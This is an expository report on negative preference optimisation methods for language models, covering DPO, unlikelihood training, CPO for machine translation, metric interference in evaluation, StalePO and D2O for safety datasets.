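# Negative preference optimisation: training language models on undesired responses

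## Good and bad examples in the training of language models

Negative preference optimisation is a family of methods for training language models mainly on responses they should not give. In most training, developers collect good answers and adjust the model until it writes text like them. These methods instead start from bad answers, such as a harmful reply, a faulty translation or a memorised piece of private data, and make the model less likely to produce them. *A Comprehensive Survey of LLM Alignment Techniques* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2024), a review by researchers at the software company Salesforce, groups three such methods together. It argues for all three on the grounds that language models now translate and summarise better than people do, so a model can write the good answers and people need only point out the bad ones.

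### Probability and imitation

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities sum to one. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model, $\theta$ its adjustable parameters, $x$ the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_t$ the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ the response tokens before it. The product shrinks quickly as responses get longer. If every token in a 100-token response has a probability of 0.8, the whole response has a probability of about two in ten billion. Practitioners therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The log-probability of that response is about −22, and raising its probability moves this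 number towards zero.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does exactly this for a set of target responses. A developer gathers prompts, each with a response worth copying, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the dataset. The sum runs only over the tokens of the response. The prompt serves as context, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, and the model gets no training signal for reproducing it.

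SFT trains a model to imitate examples. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) argued in *Contrastive Preference Optimization* that this caps the model at the quality of its training data, which matters if the human-written data has faults. They also argued that SFT has no mechanism for rejecting mistakes, and its formula indeed includes no wrong answers.

Training only on good responses includes no specific penalty for bad ones, whatever the size of the model. Probabilities at each step sum to one, so raising the target token's probability lowers that of other tokens, but these include good synonyms as well as errors. A good and a bad response to the same prompt also tend to share a topic, a register and a format, and training on one makes those shared features more likely. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) measured the effect in *ORPO* by training OPT-350M, a model with 350 million parameters, on only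 the better response from each pair in a dialogue dataset. The log-probabilities of the better and worse responses rose together, and some of the worse responses ended up more probable than the better ones. The model is tiny by present standards, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to what happens in a large one.

Imitation can still teach a model to avoid undesired responses when there is an obvious alternative to imitate. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which making refusals to toxic prompts about 5% of the training examples was often enough to get safe responses to around 95% of such prompts. A polite refusal is easy to write and fits almost any dangerous request, but there is no stock replacement for a translation that drops half a clause.

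### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

The usual remedy is to show the model two responses to the same prompt and record which is better. The better one is the preferred response, written $y_w$ (for "win"), and the other is the dispreferred response, $y_l$ (for "lose"). People often find such comparisons easier to make than expert demonstrations. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a pair may not show how strongly the annotator preferred one response. The pair also doesn't show whether both responses were good or both were bad.

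The older way to use these pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a separate reward model to predict which response people will prefer. They then train the language model to score highly on it, with a charge for drifting too far from a frozen copy of the starting model, known as the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, folded the two stages into a single loss, now known as DPO:

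$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $\rho(y)$ is the probability of a response under the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, divided by its probability under the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A ratio of 2 means that the response is twice as probable as it was before training. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$, which Rafailov and colleagues set to 0.1 by default, comes from RLHF, where a smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty for drifting from the reference model.

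The formula follows from the RLHF objective in a few steps. For any reward function $r$, the ideal model under that objective takes each response's probability under the reference model, multiplies it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Its ratio to the reference model, written $\rho^*(y)$, is therefore

$$\rho^*(y) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where the rescaling constant $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses, far too many to compute. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \rho^*(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$. A standard statistical model of choice, the Bradley–Terry model, then puts the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. Both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so the troublesome term cancels in the subtraction. What remains is the expression inside the DPO loss, and nobody has to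 train a reward model.

Before training, both ratios equal 1, so the sigmoid gives $\sigma(0) = 0.5$ and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the dispreferred one, the loss falls to 0.626 with $\beta = 0.1$. The loss is also 0.626 if the preferred response falls to half its original probability and the dispreferred one to an eighth, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two log ratios. This fall in the probability of preferred responses, called likelihood displacement, can also happen in practice. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) states that during DPO training of the 340-billion-parameter model, both likelihoods dropped steadily while the gap grew, even where the preferred responses were of high quality. The developers included an SFT term on the preferred responses.

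DPO limits its updates with a weight that is large while the model ranks the pair wrongly, relative to the reference model, and shrinks towards zero once the model ranks it correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a version without the weight, which pushed $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ up and $\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ down. On the task of summarising Reddit posts, that model produced long strings of the word "when". Every training pair had included a preferred response, so a target response does not by itself make a penalty safe.

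### Penalties without a target

The crudest penalty of all is gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training on a response in reverse. SFT lowers the loss on a response, and gradient ascent raises it, which amounts to minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

over the undesired responses. The idea is appealing. If training on a text put it into the model, undoing the training should take it out again. Researchers in unlearning, the attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data, have used it widely.

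This loss has no lower bound, because the logarithm of a probability keeps falling as the probability approaches zero. Cutting a response's probability from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand improves the loss by a certain amount, and cutting it again to one in a million improves it by the same amount. For a single token with probability $p$, the push on its raw score (the number that the model converts into a probability) is proportional to $1 - p$, so it is close to full strength when the token's probability is near zero. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, worked this out for a simple classifier and attributed what they called catastrophic collapse, the rapid loss of a model's general abilities, to it. The problem persists in newer methods. *RIFT* (2026), which reuses rejected samples by giving them reduced or negative weights in an SFT-style loss,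 reports that naively combining the reward with the log-probability causes serious practical problems.

A gentler penalty was available before any of this. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, penalised an unwanted token by adding

$$-\log(1 - p)$$

to the loss. This quantity cannot fall below zero, and it gets there as $p$ does. The push on the token's raw score is now proportional to $p$ itself. At a probability of 0.01, that makes it 0.01 where gradient ascent would apply 0.99.

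Welleck and colleagues wanted to reduce repetition. When their baseline model always chose the most probable next token, 43% of the short phrases in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. One version of their method penalised tokens that had already appeared in the preceding text. Another let the model write its own continuation and penalised the phrases it repeated there, which cut repetition substantially in fewer than 1,500 updates. In both versions, they continued ordinary training on human text alongside the penalty.

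The name "unlikelihood" has since caused some confusion. Rafailov and colleagues use it for a crude baseline that lowers $\log p$ directly, as gradient ascent does, and lacks the floor of Welleck's loss. The strings of "when" that this baseline produced are therefore not evidence against Welleck's loss, which is still used for comparison. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), for example, tests a new method against SFT, unlikelihood training and DPO.

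### The survey's premise and the three methods under it

Wang and colleagues compared more than thirty papers on thirteen properties and marked three as using negative preferences. They wrote that these studies share the premise that current models have "surpassed human performance in tasks such as translation and summarization". On this view, it is better to use model outputs as the desired responses than human-labelled ones, while undesired responses remain useful for training. Elsewhere in the survey, they put the claim more mildly, writing that "some researchers have posited" that models could write better responses than human labellers, and that these researchers therefore kept only the prompts and the undesired responses from existing datasets.

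The papers give three different reasons. Only Xu and colleagues, with contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), argue something close to the premise. They found that automatic scorers often rated model translations above human references (translations written by people and used as targets). Their method still differs slightly from the one in the survey. CPO takes three translations, two by models and one by a person, and uses the highest-scoring as the good example and the lowest-scoring as the bad one. The human reference can therefore be either the good or the bad example, and people label very little of the data.

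Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) report in *Negating Negatives* that, in the safety datasets they examined, the responses people had marked as preferred were barely less harmful than the rejected ones, and some were toxic. They argue that bad answers are easier for people to identify. Their method, distributional dispreference optimisation (D2O), contrasts human-labelled bad answers with samples from the model itself. This matches the survey's recipe well, but its justification rests on the weaker assumption that models are already helpful, not that they are better than people.

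Zhang and colleagues want models to forget private, copyrighted or dangerous material. Their loss is DPO without the preferred response, so neither a model nor a person has to write one. They make no claim about surpassing anyone. None of the three papers is about summarisation, the survey's other example.

The premise is therefore the survey's reading of this work, and other readings are possible. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) sorts preference methods by their statistical model of preference, how they limit drift from the reference model and where their data comes from, but not by whether they use positive or negative examples. Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, does group D2O and the NPO loss together, but on philosophical grounds. Cheng argues that what makes an answer good depends on the reader and the context, while errors are discrete and checkable, so a list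 of prohibitions, unlike a list of preferences, can converge. With enough prohibitions, the argument goes, nearly anything the model can still say should be acceptable. That last step looks doubtful, because a page that only repeats the word "when" breaks no rule against malware or invented citations, and a model trained with a badly designed penalty will readily produce such text. Cheng offers no new experiments and concedes that helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to define through prohibitions.

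The survey also uses "negative preference optimization" both for the whole group of methods and for one method within it, by Zhang and colleagues. A result about that one formula for unlearning need not hold for translation, so this report uses "negative preference optimization", in lower case, for the group and "NPO loss" for the formula.

Researchers differ on how to use good and bad examples. Xu and colleagues would use model-written text as the target instead of human references wherever it scores higher. Duan and colleagues would ask people to label only the bad answers, and use the model's own samples as a counterweight. Zhang and colleagues train on the bad answers alone, at least for unlearning. A fourth view is that penalties are not enough, and that training must also explicitly raise the probability of a good answer. The falling likelihoods in Nemotron-4 support this view, and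 the SFT term in CPO's loss is partly in line with it. Which view is right depends on whether models translate and summarise better than people, and on how training on model-written text affects a model. It also depends on when a penalty alone improves a model at a task, and on whether the penalty removes the behaviour or only makes it harder to bring out.

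## The case for model-written targets in translation

The limit that imitation places on a model matters most once the model can produce better outputs than some of its training examples. Xu and colleagues, at Johns Hopkins University and Microsoft, argued that translation had reached this point and designed contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) to get past the limit.

The researchers wanted to improve ALMA, a translation model with 13 billion parameters built on Meta's LLaMA-2. ALMA had learned from text in several languages and then from a small set of good human translations. It did well for its size but trailed GPT-4 and the winners of WMT, the yearly machine translation competition, and further SFT seemed unlikely to improve it much. Most of its remaining mistakes were small, such as a dropped phrase in an otherwise fine sentence.

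### How good are the human references?

Xu and colleagues give the example of a Chinese sentence about Michel Martelly and the CEP, Haiti's provisional electoral council. The human reference reads "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years." GPT-4 wrote that Martelly had been selected for the council for the fifth time in four years, and gave the council's full name. ALMA's translation was similar. Xu and colleagues called the human reference flawed because it omits information that both models include.

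The models followed the Chinese more closely, but the Chinese is wrong. Martelly was Haiti's president, and Reuters' *Haiti's president appoints new electoral council* (2014) describes him naming a nine-member council. The terse English sentence means that the council was his fifth, not that he had been picked to sit on it five times.

The mix-up comes from how the dataset was built. The sentence belongs to FLORES-200, a collection of the same sentences in about 200 languages. Goyal, Gao and colleagues built its predecessor, described in *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021), by taking 3,001 sentences from English-language Wikinews, Wikijunior and Wikivoyage pages and having professionals translate them into the other languages. *No Language Left Behind* (2022) gives the same counts of sentences and articles for FLORES-200. The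 "human reference" in the example is therefore the original, and the Chinese "source" is a translation of it, with a mistake that GPT-4 and ALMA reproduced in English.

The example still supports Xu and colleagues' argument about training, because a model asked to translate that Chinese sentence should convey its meaning, and the English original is a poor target for that. But the example isn't evidence that GPT-4 translates better than a professional.

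The same problem affects half of their larger comparison. They had GPT-4 (a preview version from November 2023) and ALMA translate 2,009 FLORES-200 sentences in each direction between English and five languages: Czech, German, Icelandic, Russian and Chinese. They scored the results with KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, two quality estimation models that compare a translation with its source text. Because these models don't need a human reference, they can score the human reference too. The table gives the share of sentences on which each model's translation scored higher than the human reference.

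| Direction | Model | Wins by KIWI-XXL | Wins by XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into English | GPT-4 | 79% | 54% |
| Into English | ALMA | 73% | 60% |
| Out of English | GPT-4 | 49% | 38% |
| Out of English | ALMA | 42% | 35% |

The models' translations into English were compared with the original English sentences. A metric that scores English against Chinese gives the original a lower score wherever the Chinese translator strayed from it, so the 79% partly reflects the translators' errors in translating out of English. Goyal and colleagues had noted this problem. They expected its effect to be marginal for languages with little training data, where systems still made many severe mistakes, but GPT-4 translating from German or Russian is a very different case.

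For translation out of English, the human references really are translations, and their average score was slightly above GPT-4's on both metrics (87.85 against 87.30 on KIWI-XXL, and 94.42 against 94.21 on XCOMET). GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one would probably win more often. Both metrics are models trained on human ratings, so the scores are predictions of how human judges would rate the translations.

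CPO chooses the target sentence by sentence, which makes sense even if the model's translation is better than the human reference on only four sentences in ten. Human references do have faults that would make this worthwhile. *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025), a review of the later FLORES+ dataset, found that its Japanese translations were consistently in the polite register, although the source sentences came from written media such as Wikinews.

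### Picking the best and worst of three

Xu and colleagues built CPO's preference data from three translations of each source sentence: the human reference, one by GPT-4 and one by ALMA itself. They averaged each translation's KIWI-XXL and XCOMET scores and kept only the highest- and lowest-scoring translations as the preference pair.

The dispreferred translation can be quite good, since it only has to be the weakest of three strong candidates. Xu and colleagues saw this as an advantage because a nearly correct translation can teach the model about small omissions, which a garbled one cannot. Human references made up 17% to 27% of the preference data, depending on the language pair.

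Xu and colleagues also added some pairs that people had judged, comparing GPT-4 with Google Translate on Wikipedia sentences translated into German and Chinese. For German, the judges preferred GPT-4 in 435 cases and Google in 418, with 203 ties. Adding these pairs made almost no difference to ALMA's scores. Xu and colleagues suggested that this was due to the many ties and possible bias among the judges, since they sometimes thought GPT-4 better where the judges had chosen Google. That may be right, but people and metrics can also disagree about which translation should be the target.

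### The CPO loss

DPO compares the model in training with a reference model, which means storing a second model and running it on every example. Xu and colleagues replaced the reference model with a uniform one, $U$, that gives every translation the same probability. The terms containing $U$ then cancel:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{U} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{U} = \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

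This leaves a preference loss that needs only one model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prefer}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\big]$$

The change saves memory and time, but it also affects how much the model learns from each pair. Under DPO every pair starts with a loss of 0.693, whereas under $\mathcal{L}_{\text{prefer}}$ the starting loss depends on the probability the model already assigns to each translation. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the log-probabilities are −20 for the preferred translation and −10 for the dispreferred one, the loss is 1.31. With the two values swapped, the loss is 0.31 and the pair has less effect on the update. Training therefore concentrates from the first step on pairs where the model assigns the dispreferred translation a higher probability. Length also affects the starting loss, because log-probabilities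 are summed over tokens and longer translations tend to have lower totals.

Xu and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason for the uniform model. They proved that if the reference model is an ideal model, $\pi_w$, that always produces the preferred translation, the DPO loss plus a constant can never exceed $\mathcal{L}_{\text{prefer}}$. Lowering $\mathcal{L}_{\text{prefer}}$ therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss. But if the ideal model gives the preferred translation a probability of 1, it must give every other translation a probability of 0, and the constant, which is the average of $\beta \log \pi_w(y_l \mid x)$, becomes minus infinity. In that limit, the bounded quantity is $\beta$ times the plain difference between the two log-probabilities. This is the unweighted loss with which Rafailov and colleagues trained a model that produced strings of the word "when". The proof therefore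 explains little about why CPO works, and the experiments are a better guide.

Like DPO, the preference loss allows likelihood displacement. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues required the trained model to stay close to $\pi_w$. They measured closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Because $\pi_w$ puts all its probability on the preferred translation, the divergence reduces to $-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, which is the SFT loss. With both parts weighted equally, the full loss is

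$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prefer}} - \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\right]$$

### Results and ablations

Xu and colleagues trained on only about 22,000 sentence pairs, for one pass, and adjusted 12 million added parameters, about 0.1% of the model's size. They called the result ALMA-R and tested it on sentences from the 2021 and 2022 WMT competitions. They also trained ALMA on the same data with DPO, and with SFT on the preferred translations alone. The table shows averages over five languages. BLEU is an older metric that counts the word sequences a translation shares with the human reference.

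| System | KIWI-XXL, out of English | XCOMET, out of English | BLEU, out of English | KIWI-XXL, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 83.47 | 92.85 | – | 80.10 |
| GPT-4 | 83.83 | 93.23 | 33.23 | 82.60 |
| ALMA | 82.66 | 92.76 | 31.87 | 81.50 |
| ALMA with SFT | 82.42 | 92.54 | 30.90 | 81.99 |
| ALMA with DPO | 82.07 | 92.25 | 30.87 | 81.36 |
| ALMA with CPO (ALMA-R) | 85.74 | 94.05 | 27.03 | 82.43 |

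For translation from English, CPO raised ALMA's KIWI-XXL score by about three points, putting it above GPT-4 and the WMT winners' average of 84.81. Xu and colleagues used a conversion in which a gain of 1.24 points on this metric matches human judgement about 80% of the time. For translation into English, the gain was 0.93 points, and the resulting model, ALMA-R, scored just below GPT-4.

The SFT row fits the argument about flawed targets least well. Supervised fine-tuning on the same preferred translations, each scored the best of three by the metrics, left ALMA slightly worse at translating out of English. Better targets were evidently not enough, and much of the improvement from preference training came from the contrast with a worse translation.

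The contrast alone was not enough either, since DPO also lowered the scores. When Xu and colleagues added the likelihood term to DPO, its out-of-English score on KIWI-XXL rose from 82.07 to 84.74, most of the way to CPO's 85.74. Removing either term from the CPO loss made the results worse.

They then tested whether any bad translation would work as the negative. They kept the preferred translations and made artificial negatives from them by deleting words with probability 0.15 and swapping neighbouring words with probability 0.3. The out-of-English KIWI-XXL score fell from 85.74 to 83.13, only half a point above untrained ALMA. A model that already writes fluent German learns little from rejecting scrambled sentences. Realistic errors are harder to find, and strong models supplied most of them here, so model-written text was useful as both the preferred and the rejected translation.

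### The same metrics chose the data and graded it

Xu and colleagues used KIWI-XXL and XCOMET both to choose the translations ALMA was trained to copy and to evaluate the results. If these metrics favour something that human readers don't, such as a certain kind of phrasing, CPO could train ALMA to produce it, and the scores would rise without any improvement in the translations. BLEU fell from 31.87 to 27.03, which is consistent with this possibility, but also with Xu and colleagues' explanation that BLEU penalises a good translation for using different words from a mediocre human reference.

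Xu and colleagues anticipated the objection. They rebuilt the preference data with only one of the two metrics, and the score on the other still rose. When XCOMET alone chose the pairs, the KIWI-XXL score for translation out of English reached 85.43. They also graded ALMA-R with BLEURT, a metric from outside the family that includes KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, and its score rose by about one point out of English and 0.8 into English. They also argued that the metrics could not be that easy to exploit, since SFT and DPO on the same data had failed to raise the scores. This argument is weak, because a loss that helps the model learn more from the same data could also help it learn more of the data's biases.

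Later work has also weakened the other checks. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) studied metric interference, the use of the same or related metrics to build a system and to evaluate it. In one experiment, they generated 20 candidate translations of each sentence and kept the one a metric scored highest. When they used COMET, a relative of KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, to select English to Chinese translations, the average COMET score rose from 87.22 to 88.38, while chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters, fell from 43.23 to 39.75. Selecting with BLEURT distorted COMET's scores similarly, but less. The two metrics correlate strongly, probably because their training data and designs are alike, so BLEURT is not a very independent check.

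Pombal and colleagues did not test preference training, but they list it as an indirect form of interference and expect indirect forms to do less damage. Their other experiment, which used metrics to select ordinary training data, supports this. Each metric favoured the model trained on its own selection, but selection also improved scores on most metrics, including the ones that count shared words and characters. CPO's out-of-English results look more like the experiment with 20 candidates, because neural metric scores rose while BLEU fell. This is suggestive at best, since the same pattern can have another cause.

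Xu and colleagues also collected human ratings. Four bilingual speakers each rated ALMA's and ALMA-R's English translations of 100 Chinese sentences on a scale from 0 to 6, without knowing which model had produced which. ALMA averaged 4.86 and ALMA-R 5.16. ALMA-R was better on 37.5% of the sentences and worse on 22.2%, with ties on the rest. This is good evidence that CPO improved translation in that direction. However, it covers only one of ten directions, and the one with the largest KIWI-XXL gain into English. The biggest gains overall were out of English, where there were no human ratings. The raters also never saw a human reference, so their ratings cannot show that model-written targets are better than human ones.

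Evaluation practice has since become more careful. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) selects translations with one metric, grades them with several others, including BLEU, and adds human evaluation for English-to-Japanese translation.

### Where the candidates come from

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024), in *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, repeated the CPO experiment with the same base model, source sentences and training settings, but varied the candidate translations. Some of the researchers work at Unbabel, which released KIWI-XXL and XCOMET. The table shows some of their results for translation out of English, using preference pairs chosen with XCOMET.

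| Training of ALMA | XCOMET | CometKiwi | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.91 | 81.17 | 49.49 |
| SFT on the best of three | 92.38 | 81.67 | 50.28 |
| CPO, best and worst of three | 92.75 | 83.60 | 47.69 |
| CPO without human references | 92.44 | 81.97 | 50.67 |
| CPO, human reference always preferred | 86.97 | 80.01 | 39.81 |
| CPO, GPT-4 always preferred | 90.50 | 78.81 | 50.22 |
| CPO, only ALMA's own translations | 92.87 | 83.47 | 49.11 |

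CPO beat SFT on the metric used to choose the data, as Xu and colleagues had found, but it lowered chrF, while SFT raised it. Removing the human references from the pool eliminated the fall in chrF, but also about two thirds of the gain on CometKiwi.

When the human reference was always the preferred response, CPO left ALMA worse than before on all three metrics. SFT on the same human references raised all three slightly, so the references were suitable to imitate, and the damage came from contrasting them with the dispreferred translations. A plausible explanation is that the dispreferred translation was often ALMA's own or close to it, and penalising it pushed the model away from sentences it could write well towards ones it would rarely produce.

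Always preferring GPT-4's translations also failed for translation out of English, where both neural metrics fell below those of ALMA before CPO training, although they still rose for translation into English. This is evidence against the simplest version of the premise in Wang and colleagues' survey, in which model outputs always replace human references as the desired responses. CPO did better when it could prefer the human reference for some sentences and a model's translation for others.

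For the last row, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues sampled 50 translations of each sentence from ALMA itself and formed pairs from them, without using GPT-4 or human references. Responses sampled from the model being trained are called on-policy responses. After some tuning, these pairs nearly matched the three-source mixture on the neural metrics, with hardly any loss in chrF. The best pairs had a preferred translation scoring about 5% above ALMA's usual output and a dispreferred one about 10% below it. A very wide quality gap made the results worse, which is consistent with what Xu and colleagues saw with scrambled negatives. All of these results rest on automatic metrics. They show that on-policy pairs make the metrics agree with each other better, but not that readers would notice a difference.

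### What later methods kept and changed

Cui, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CRPO*, took up on-policy candidates and added a rule for choosing between them. They sampled 64 translations of each sentence from a 7-billion-parameter version of ALMA and scored them with smaller relatives of CPO's two metrics. The highest-scoring translation became the preferred response. For the dispreferred one, they looked for a translation that was clearly worse but that the model found more probable. One version of their selection score is

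$$K\,[R(y_w) - R(y_l)] + [\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)]$$

where $R$ is the average metric score, between 0 and 1, and $K$ is set to 50 to put the two parts on a similar scale. Suppose the preferred translation scores 0.9 and another scores 0.8, which contributes 5 points. If the worse translation has a log-probability of −15 and the better one −20, the model is wrong about the pair and the total is 10. If the log-probabilities are the other way round, the total is 0, and the method discards the pair because the model already has it right.

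Cui and colleagues returned to DPO with a reference model but kept CPO's likelihood term. On the smaller KIWI metric, base ALMA averaged 0.731 over ten directions. Training on CPO's original triplets raised this to 0.737, and training on the new pairs raised it to 0.746. With the CPO loss on both datasets, the triplets gave 0.739 and the new pairs 0.745, so the choice of pairs mattered more than the choice between the two losses. They attributed the triplets' lower scores to the mismatch between ALMA's own style and text from other sources. They also reported a gain on BLEURT, but no human evaluation.

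*StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, September 2026) departs further from CPO. The team, at Amazon, had a large stock of post-edits, which are machine translations corrected by people. But these were corrections of older systems' output, and the team's current model, the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, already translated better on most counts. The post-edits were still better in a few respects, such as following the company's style guide. The human-corrected text is the better one in each pair but still not worth copying, so the worry that motivated CPO has become an everyday business problem.

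CPO's likelihood term would raise the probability of these post-edits, which Dhaipule and colleagues call directly harmful in their setting. Their loss lowers both responses and uses the difference between them as the signal:

$$\sigma(r(y_w)) - \sigma(r(y_w) - r(y_l)) + \lambda \max\left(0,\ \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_b \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_b \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $r(y)$ is $\beta$ times the log of the response's probability ratio to the reference model, plus a term that measures how far the model's predictions have moved at each token. The response $y_b$ is a translation that the model wrote before training, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the last part of the loss. Ignoring the token term, the pushes on the post-edit's probability cancel at the start, so only the old system's output loses probability. Once a gap has opened between the two, the first part of the loss outweighs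 the second for the post-edit, and the post-edit's probability begins to fall too. The last part has no effect while $y_b$ is at least as probable as before training, and pushes its probability back up if it drops.

Dhaipule and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge what share of English-to-Hindi segments passed seven quality checks. StalePO raised this share by 14.9 percentage points, while SFT on the post-edits raised it by 1.8 and DPO lowered it by 0.4. Professional translators who checked 2,000 segments found a gain of 13.8 points for StalePO, so this result has firmer human support than either CPO's or CRPO's. However, the share of segments passing the accuracy check fell by 5.4 points according to the model judge and by 3.5 according to the translators, partly because the trained model left more words untranslated. For English to Turkish, the gain on the seven checks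 was 4.6 points, measured without human evaluation.

StalePO does not imitate a translation, but it still depends on a good one. Pushing both responses down without the anchor gained only 0.6 points. Adding the anchor raised the gain to 7.4, and the token term accounted for the rest. StalePO thus used the model's own earlier translation as a floor to stay above, whereas CPO would have used the best candidate as a target to move towards. Dhaipule and colleagues did not run CPO, and used plain SFT as a stand-in for methods that imitate the preferred response. They recommend such methods when the preferred translation is better than what the model can already write.

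## The case for human labels on bad answers only

Safety datasets have much the same problem as Dhaipule and colleagues' post-edits, because annotators often have to choose between two harmful responses. Duan and colleagues designed distributional dispreference optimisation (D2O) to work without the preferred responses.

### Noise in the preferred responses

Duan and colleagues examined two datasets. Anthropic's HH pairs a preferred response with a rejected one in each dialogue. PKU-SafeRLHF, from Peking University, also labels each response as safe or unsafe. In 47% of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, both responses are unsafe. In 37%, only the preferred response is safe, and in 16% both are safe. When both are unsafe, DPO trains the model to favour a harmful response over a slightly worse one.

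In the paper's appendix on label noise, GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair and chose the human-preferred one in 34% of HH pairs and 48% of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, though some of the remaining pairs may have been ties. The paper's opening figure gives 54% and 56% for GPT-4, but the appendix attributes those results to GPT-3.5. A reward model scored the human-preferred response higher in 55% of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, little better than chance. The average gap between the two responses' scores was 0.27 points, and the scores had a standard deviation of about 1.5.

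The toxicity figures are harder to interpret because Duan and colleagues report them inconsistently. A classifier flagged 34% of the preferred responses in one dataset and 8% in the other. In one table, the 34% is for HH, but in a later discussion it is for PKU-SafeRLHF. The later version fits better with their finding that the same classifier flagged 41% of all PKU-SafeRLHF responses. If it had flagged only 8% of the preferred half, it would have needed to flag about 73% of the other half, but it flagged only 47% of the responses that people had marked unsafe.

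Other researchers have found noise in human preference labels. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) reports that automatic quality scores agreed with human choices on 68% of about 5,200 pairs. Where the two disagreed, training on the automatic scores gave better results than training on the human labels. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that wrong labels can distort what DPO learns, and says that practitioners therefore tend to use it on carefully cleaned data.

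This noise doesn't by itself favour keeping only the bad half of each pair. If an annotator picks the wrong response, the better one becomes the negative example, so the mistake spoils both halves. Duan and colleagues avoid this by taking their negatives from responses that annotators separately marked unsafe. But the same labels could also pick out good responses. Going by the 37% figure, the training set of about 297,000 pairs should have some 110,000 in which the preferred response is safe and the other is not. Duan and colleagues did not run DPO on just those pairs, so their experiments can't show whether human-preferred responses make poor targets in general or only when they are unsafe.

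### Are labels on bad answers more reliable?

The best argument for trusting the negative labels is that a single slur or dangerous instruction is enough to make a response harmful, whereas a good response must be free of every kind of harm. Duan and colleagues add that people have studied and defined categories such as hate speech and misinformation for years, and cite psychological research showing that people are more sensitive to negative information.

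People who are more sensitive to harm don't necessarily label it more accurately, though, since someone who notices every hint of danger may also mark harmless answers as unsafe. The toxicity classifier flagged 47% of the responses marked unsafe and 41% of the dataset as a whole, which is weak evidence that the labels are accurate. Either the classifier misses a lot of harm or the human labels are noisy too, and we can't tell which from these figures. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that the noise in negative labels needs further study.

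The D2O paper assumes that models are already helpful, citing earlier work suggesting that helpfulness is comparatively easy to achieve. D2O needs only a model that can, with some prompting, write a better response than one people have marked as harmful.

### Averaging the model's own responses

D2O needs one human-labelled bad response, $y_l$, for each prompt. The model then writes $K$ responses of its own, $y_1$ to $y_K$, which serve as anchors. When generating these, developers put a moral instruction before the prompt, such as a request to avoid anything dangerous, illegal or racist. They leave the instruction out during training, so the model learns to respond the same way without it.

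The loss compares the average change in the anchors' log-probabilities with the change for the bad response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{D2O}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log \rho(y_i) - \alpha \log \rho(y_l)\right)\right]$$

Here $\rho(y)$ is the same probability ratio as in the DPO loss. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the two parts. The general version allows a different reference model for each part, but Duan and colleagues used the untrained model for both in their main experiment.

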